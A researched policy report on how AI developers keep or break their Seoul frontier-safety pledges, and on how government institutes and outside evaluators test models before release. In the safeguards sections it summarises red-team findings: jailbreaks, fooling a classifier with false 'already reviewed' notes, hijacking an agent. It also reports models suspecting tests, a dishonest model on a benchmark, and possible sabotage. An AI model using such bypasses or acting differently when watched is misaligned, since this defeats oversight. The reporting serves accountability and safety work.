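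The testers switch off the model's refusals and find that it can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. This is alarming, but so far it shows only that the model needs safeguards, not that OpenAI has breached its framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the framework classes this ability as "High" and allows OpenAI to release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

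They would also need to know exactly where the company had set its threshold in the version of the framework in force on the day of the decision, which may no longer be the current one. Most companies define their thresholds in words. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds are more flexible, and a threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared depends on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Two competent teams could run the same experiment and disagree about whether the help was significant.

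To judge the remaining risk, the testers would have to attack the product the public will use, with its filters and account checks in place. The company might strengthen or loosen those protections before release, so a result from a month earlier may not apply.

The commitment depends on what the company itself assessed, so even a successful attack on the finished product would not show whether the company kept it. A developer that carefully judged the risk to be acceptable and got it wrong kept the promise, while one that released the same model with the same safeguards but never made the assessment broke it. To tell these cases apart, a checker needs a record of what results the decision-makers had, when they decided, who approved the release and whether anyone objected.

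The promise also covers development, and a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest level, "Critical". A test shortly before release would come too late to catch a breach of that rule.

Testing a model's capabilities may do little to settle whether a company kept its safety commitments, as a dispute over an OpenAI model in February 2026 shows. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. The company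 replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. Further hacking tests would not have resolved the dispute, because everyone agreed that the model was good at hacking.

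Outside capability tests are most useful against a different kind of breach, in which a company declares a model below a threshold when it is not. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said its old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

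### Who published a framework

The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had kept their promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

The press release does not name the six, but they may well be the six original signatories that still lacked the promised kind of framework in December: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other ten on METR's December list are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had produced only a draft by the deadline. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and NVIDIA have frameworks, and the Chinese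 developers MiniMax and 01.AI do not.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in May 2025. METR also counted twelve in December, so companies that had missed the deadline by more than a few months seem to have felt little pressure to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight remaining signatories, three of them Chinese, as having failed to honour the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in 2026.

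This is the clearest breach in the record, and anyone could find it online. Nonprofits and academics did the counting, and neither national institute seems to have published its own count.

Publishing a document is also an easy requirement to meet. METR checks the frameworks for nine elements, such as thresholds, security measures and conditions for stopping. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's sets neither, although the promise to halt is central to commitment IV.

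METR's method records only what a company has written down, not what it does. A company that hasn't stated a stopping condition might still stop, but outsiders have nothing specific to hold it to.

In SaferAI's study, which looks more closely at quality, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. They suggest that the low scores may be natural for such a young field when it is compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. That is a fair defence of the companies' methods but a weaker defence of vague wording, because a company can say clearly what it will do even if the science is immature.

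### xAI: a late framework and a precise threshold

xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The company published a fuller *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) on 20 August, six months after the deadline. In between, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish alongside a new model, as Fortune (2025) reported in July. At the end of August TIME wrote that no report had yet appeared.

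The August framework did set a numerical threshold, which most others lack. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a dishonesty benchmark. Gallagher writes that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK.

xAI replied that the model was for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher's counterargument is that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

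Testing the model is almost enough to check this pledge, because the company had named both the test and the pass mark. A national institute could have run MASK on the model and compared the result with the pass mark in the framework. The only remaining dispute was whether the rule covered this kind of model. The case also suggests why a company might prefer vague language, since failure to keep a promise to release only "sufficiently honest" models would have been less visible.

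The Midas Project tracked both the framework and the score, and journalists noticed the missing Grok 4 report. None of these accounts describes any public intervention by the UK institute or by the centre in the US, where xAI is based. xAI revised its framework again on 30 December 2025. In the new version, xAI says the framework complies with California's transparency law for frontier AI, so the state legislature has had at least some influence on the document.

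### Google: a model card three weeks late

The best-documented dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google described at its release as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks. The question was when Google had to publish its safety results, and what it had to disclose about outside testers. The main events of 2025 were:

- **25 March:** Google released the model as "experimental", without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.
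- **3 April:** A Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the experimental label was the reason for the missing report, and that safety tests had already taken place. TIME notes that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users.
- **9 April:** Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the UK or US institute had tested the model.
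- **16 April:** Google published a short model card with no mention of external testing.
- **28 April:** It added a 17-page document with specific results. This reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.
- **29 August:** The campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

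PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and independent groups test each model and when. The published list of signatories has since grown to 63 and includes MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures.

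Google replied that it was "fulfilling" its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks. A spokesperson told TIME that the UK institute and several outside groups, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google had shared the model with the UK institute only after releasing it.

Whether this was a breach depends on which commitment is at issue. Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google said it had done one. The text doesn't require a company to publish the results on the same day. It also doesn't define deployment, so Google could argue, though weakly, that releasing a model labelled "experimental" didn't count. PauseAI's own background note, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses the company only of violating the spirit of Commitment I.

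The complaint under commitment VIII is stronger. For about five months after the release, Google did not say publicly what part governments had played in its tests, even when reporters asked directly. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google has some room to disagree because the commitment sets no deadline, but the promise seems to mean little if a company can ignore the question for that long.

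The UK institute played a small part and said little publicly. It knew when it had received the model, so it could have answered the journalists' question, but Google answered it instead, under pressure from the letter. Before that, in early July, a member of Parliament had asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a framework that Google had recently published, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), but did not say whether Google had complied.

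Clark revealed that the UK institute was in ongoing discussions with all the major developers about putting their frameworks into practice, so its work on the frameworks had continued in private after it stopped publishing on the subject. Neither side has said that the discussions covered the missing model card.

The letter is also a rare example of a domestic compliance constituency pressing a company to keep its pledge. PauseAI's volunteers emailed their representatives, who signed the letter, and Google then disclosed some of what commitment VIII had called for. This happened in the UK, whose government is not Google's home government under the commitments. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about other companies too but chose Google because it was nearby. DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

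Miller could also have cited other companies. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, and announced that GPT-4.1 would have no such report because it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text partly supports that explanation, since it applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Critics also said Meta's report on Llama 4 had too little detail.

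Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had conducted further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible, but confirming it would require Google's internal records.

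A national institute with early access might have known which model it was. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute their latest models before release, as Google had done with Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

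### Anthropic: a promise withdrawn in public

Anthropic announced its change of policy itself, so nobody had to uncover it. It had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy set capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. This was close to commitment IV, and in some respects more detailed.

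On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could result in "a world that is less safe". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that a lack of effective regulation had contributed to the decision.

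The argument about competitors has some merit. A pause by one company does little for safety if a less careful rival releases an equally capable model a month later, and the company that paused may lose its influence over how others behave. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and a pledge to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Gallagher points out that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

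It is less clear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. They allow signatories to change their approaches if they publish the change and their reasons, and Anthropic did both. However, that clause covers how a company meets the commitments, and the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks is itself a commitment. On a strict reading, a company may revise its thresholds or tests, but it may not reserve the right to go ahead with a model above the threshold because a competitor might. The strict reading seems better, because otherwise a signatory could drop any promise by explaining why it no longer wanted to keep it.

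Many people outside Anthropic who followed the policy closely thought the company had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Neither national body publicly ruled on whether they were right.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes regular risk reports, rules for external review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These could give an outsider more to examine than the old policy did, even though the company has promised less. Anthropic lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as taking effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so anyone checking a release from that spring would first have to find out which version applied.

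The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

### What the outside grades measure

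The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven experts graded nine companies from A (best) to F (fail) on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published the averaged grades in July. Two of the companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments.

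| Company | Seoul signatory | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- |

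These grades do not measure whether companies kept their promises. The experts also considered current harms, military work and plans for much more powerful AI, none of which the Seoul commitments address directly. Anthropic came first even though it had just withdrawn its best-known promise. Z.ai, which never published a framework, finished above xAI, which had published one. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to regulation in China. An index like this helps customers or investors compare companies' general attitudes to safety, but a monitor of the pledges would need to grade each promise separately.

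The Midas Project's Watchtower tracker comes closer to that. It records changes to companies' policies and apparent violations of them, and it supplied much of the evidence in the xAI, OpenAI and Deep Think cases. Its staff can compare two versions of a framework, check a published test score against a threshold and ask a press office questions, but they cannot demand the minutes of the meeting at which a company approved a release.

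An independent reviewer working inside the company might get the decision records that neither METR nor a national institute can demand. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that companies commission outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and reports that Anthropic and G42 had promised to do so by May 2025. The company would still choose the reviewer, and Gallagher warns that an audit is worth little if the company has written rules that are easy to meet.

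## How does a voluntary pre-deployment test work?

In a voluntary pre-deployment test, a developer and an institute first agree on which risks to examine. The developer then gives the institute access to an unreleased model, and the institute's staff test it in the time available before launch. The institute can stop testing at any point. Its staff report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The institute has no power to block the release.

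### The agreements

The US centre signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that provides for access to the company's "major new models" before and after their release. The centre also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes had already agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

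On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

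The announcement also says that earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* applied this to the deals with the three new partners. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, so the centre seems to have renegotiated those two as well.

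The stated purpose of the agreements changed between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 announcement was about safety research and linked the tests to voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the Biden administration. The 2026 announcement is about national security, product improvements and the state of international competition in AI. It doesn't mention any company's commitments, and neither announcement mentions the Seoul summit.

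The UK institute's agreements are looser, at least as its staff and partners describe them. Microsoft announced its American and British agreements together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. With the US centre, it will develop shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. With the UK institute, it will research how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the same work in a few sentences. Neither statement includes a promise to give the UK institute access to models before their release.

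The AI Security Institute describes its agreement with Google DeepMind as a research partnership that includes shared access to data. Google has given the institute at least one model, Gemini 3, before release, but the institute's description of the agreement includes no requirement that Google do so again.

The Commerce Department has announced its agreements without disclosing their terms. It has not specified which models count as "major", how many days before release the developer must hand them over, whether testers get the final version, or what happens if the developer stops cooperating. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, and presumably it can also leave one. The government can also narrow an agreement, and may have done so when it renegotiated the first two around national security.

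### Scope, access and time

Each institute has to stay within its mandate. The US centre concentrates on cyber-attacks and on biological and chemical weapons, while the UK institute also studies misalignment and loss of control. The developer can narrow the scope further by limiting what it makes available. OpenAI says it asks outside laboratories to test a particular capability and lets them use their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included hacking, deception and planning laboratory experiments.

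What the testers can learn also depends on how much of the system they can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the evaluator sends the model questions and sees only its answers, much as a customer would.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also gets a limited view of what happens inside the model.
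- **White-box:** the evaluator can inspect everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the records of its development.

Hurel and colleagues argue that developers restrict access because they fear theft, leaks and tampering, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Google funded their research, which covers private evaluators rather than government regulators. Still, developers have much the same reasons to be careful with any outsider.

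The two institutes have often had more access to models than customers get. According to NIST, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced safeguards or none. This helps testers because a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain detailed information about them, and a tester who gets only refusals can't tell how much the safeguards are blocking.

Some developers also let testers read a model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. In late 2025, the UK institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for signs that they would sabotage safety research. Its staff could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Because each company decides how much access to give, the institute can understand one company's model much better than another's.

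The developer also decides how much time testers have, because it chooses when to hand over the model and when to release it. METR complained about the limited time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Short tests are likely to underestimate a model's abilities, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. METR said it expected higher scores with more effort.

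When testing starts late, testers also lose the chance to get safeguards changed before the launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about a model that Anthropic withheld in September 2026.

### An early example: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024, the two institutes published a detailed account of their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released on 22 October. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the report shows what testers do once they have access. The following month, the institutes published a similar evaluation, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

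US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two bodies then called themselves, worked in four stages during what they describe as a limited period of access:

1. They ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results, looking for technical problems that might have held the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the test environments to remove those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
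4. They reviewed the results and wrote their report, correcting a few remaining bugs on the way.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it used software tools to complete a task in several steps. The testers' program sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote its reasoning and proposed a command. The program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent it all back. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

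The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the new model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The main capability scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
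| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK | 36% solved | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = the best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% |

Some of these differences mean very little. The gap between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. The testers also spent much less on running the models than people would have cost for the same work, so a user with a bigger budget might have got better results.

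In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model did worse than human experts on most of them, but with specialist software it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

The safeguard results were much worse for Anthropic. The UK testers had developed a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) against the previous Sonnet, and they tried it unchanged on the new one. The new model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

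Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch and released the model anyway. The institutes published their findings four weeks later and warned readers not to take the results as showing whether the system "is safe or appropriate for release".

That disclaimer limits what the report can show about whether Anthropic kept a promise. The report shows that Anthropic gave two governments access to the model and heard back from them before releasing it. Finding a breach would have required comparing the results with Anthropic's own thresholds, which the institutes did not set out to do. The danger from weak safeguards depends on what the model can do, and its abilities in the published biology tests were mostly modest.

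### A recent example: Kimi K3

The latest joint evaluation on NIST's publication list covers a model that was already public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has not signed the Seoul commitments, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The two institutes published their preliminary results a week later in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best openly downloadable model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20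 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which suggests it could break into a small, badly defended company network if somebody gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

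The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally requires the developer's help. They noted that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall rating on ExploitBench alone. The UK's AI Security Institute had separately said that it would test Kimi K3 the same way as other open models once anyone could download it.

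An institute can test a public model without the company's agreement, but a test after release cannot show whether the company assessed the model beforehand.

Testers can also stop an evaluation themselves, as the UK institute did when it paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had acted against real people and that the institute changed its testing protocols as a result.

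### Finding and fixing weak safeguards

The clearest benefits of voluntary access have come from longer work on safeguards, where testers report a weakness, the company fixes it and the testers try again. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The centre's staff had early access to learn how the system worked, but they attacked it only after its release in July. They found two new security flaws and at first thought that an attacker couldn't use either. Then they combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they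 had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute worked on the safeguards that should stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave its staff:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- versions of the models without some of their usual refusals;
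- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the reasoning of the separate AI models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the option to turn off individual protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The two teams met about once a week. The UK testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced bans and how it trained its filters. The testers had found, for example, product settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find jailbreaks that worked on almost any request, but only by using sophisticated methods and setting off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

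Anthropic cooperated about as closely. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that both institutes tested several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to detect attempts to bypass a model's rules. Testing began before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and continued afterwards. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, along with internal documents and the classifiers' live scores, so that testers could see how close each attempt came to working. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

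Government testers fooled an early classifier by adding false notes to the text, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had good reason to present the work as a success. But the institutes broadly support the accounts. NIST describes "concrete security improvements" at both companies, and the AI Security Institute pointed its readers to the two posts. The companies still chose which weaknesses to fix and how. If either company had ignored a report, the public would probably not have found out from these posts.

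The safeguards can still be broken after the fixes. In December 2025, the UK institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. Its testers had once needed minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request, but by then they needed longer.

OpenAI concluded that continuing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single test before each launch. That is plausible for security, since the most useful discoveries came from people who had spent months with the systems. But continuing work is less convenient for checking pledges because it isn't tied to any particular release, and checking the Seoul commitments requires knowing whether a company assessed a given model before deploying it.

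### What the results can prove about a pledge

Companies cite these tests when they explain how they keep their promises. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists its work with both institutes and with METR. A test is good evidence that a company let outsiders examine a model, and the institute's records would show whether that happened before the release.

Test results are stronger evidence when they reveal a problem than when they don't. If testers break a safeguard, it is breakable, whatever the company says. If they fail, they might have succeeded with more time. Similarly, a high score on a hacking test shows that a model has at least that much ability, but a low score doesn't show that the model lacks it.

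Even a thorough test just before release can miss what happened earlier, while the company was developing the model and using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise in this period, for example if a misaligned model tampers with its successor. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, a private evaluator, had an interest in this conclusion because it was hoping to work inside AI companies at the time. The argument is still sound, because an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot check how the company used it beforehand. The US centre's tests of unreleased models may cover part of this gap.

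A company can also change a model after outsiders have tested it. The two institutes warned that their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not apply to an updated version. One remedy is to test twice. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. A second test covers changes to the model before launch, but not changes to its safeguards afterwards. Even a successful fix makes the earlier results out of date, so the testers have to test again to check it.

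A harder problem is that a model may realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Testers can make their tests more realistic. In late 2025, the UK institute built a coding environment that four leading models could not reliably tell apart from real use. But in December 2026, the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 very often considered that it might be in a test. Such suspicion casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, because a model that behaves dangerously when it suspects it is being watched is unlikely to be safer when it doesn't. It also matters more for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do, although a model could in principle hide its abilities too.

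### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, private evaluators gained a kind of access that neither institute has described having. METR began in February with a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR examine the most capable internal models it had at the time, including their unedited reasoning. METR looked for risks from misalignment and did not tie the study to any release.

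Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It presented this as a way to keep two recent promises: its own pledge of stronger outside assessment and a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

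Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Its arrangement with METR is somewhat weaker, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

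METR seems better placed than either institute to check a pledge, because people who work alongside the company's risk assessors have a fair chance of learning when an assessment took place, what it found and whether it affected the decision to release. The institutes' advantage is their access to government expertise. Anthropic credits governments with expertise in intelligence and in how real attackers operate, which a nonprofit would struggle to match. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

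OpenAI's version is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside groups that will work with the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

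In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House accord, but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo did at least secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so it can disclose what OpenAI did not let it examine.

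## What happens when access is delayed or withheld?

Neither institute can require a developer to share a model. If a developer withholds one, they can test the public version later, ask a minister to intervene, or go without testing it. The UK institute struggled to get access to some models in its first months. In September 2026 it missed a major Anthropic release, and the White House asked American developers to let US agencies test new models first. The administration reportedly dropped that request within three weeks, and the UK institute has since tested new models from both companies concerned.

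### The dispute in 2024

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that developers were not giving the UK institute the early access it expected. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had voluntarily agreed to such testing at the summit.

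In May the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned". If the reports were true, the MPs wrote, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. They asked the government to publish:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found;
- whether developers had changed anything as a result, or had refused to;
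- which models the institute had failed to get, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification.

This is close to what a monitor of summit pledges would publish. But the committee could only make requests, and because the parliamentary session was about to end, it had to address many of its recommendations to the next government. Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share, but got no reply.

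The MPs were careful to call the Bletchley agreement "reported". The chair's statement from the summit mainly covered what governments would do, so a company accused of refusing access could dispute which models it had promised to hand over and when. The Seoul commitments, which companies signed the same month, did little to settle this, because they let each company decide when outside testing is appropriate.

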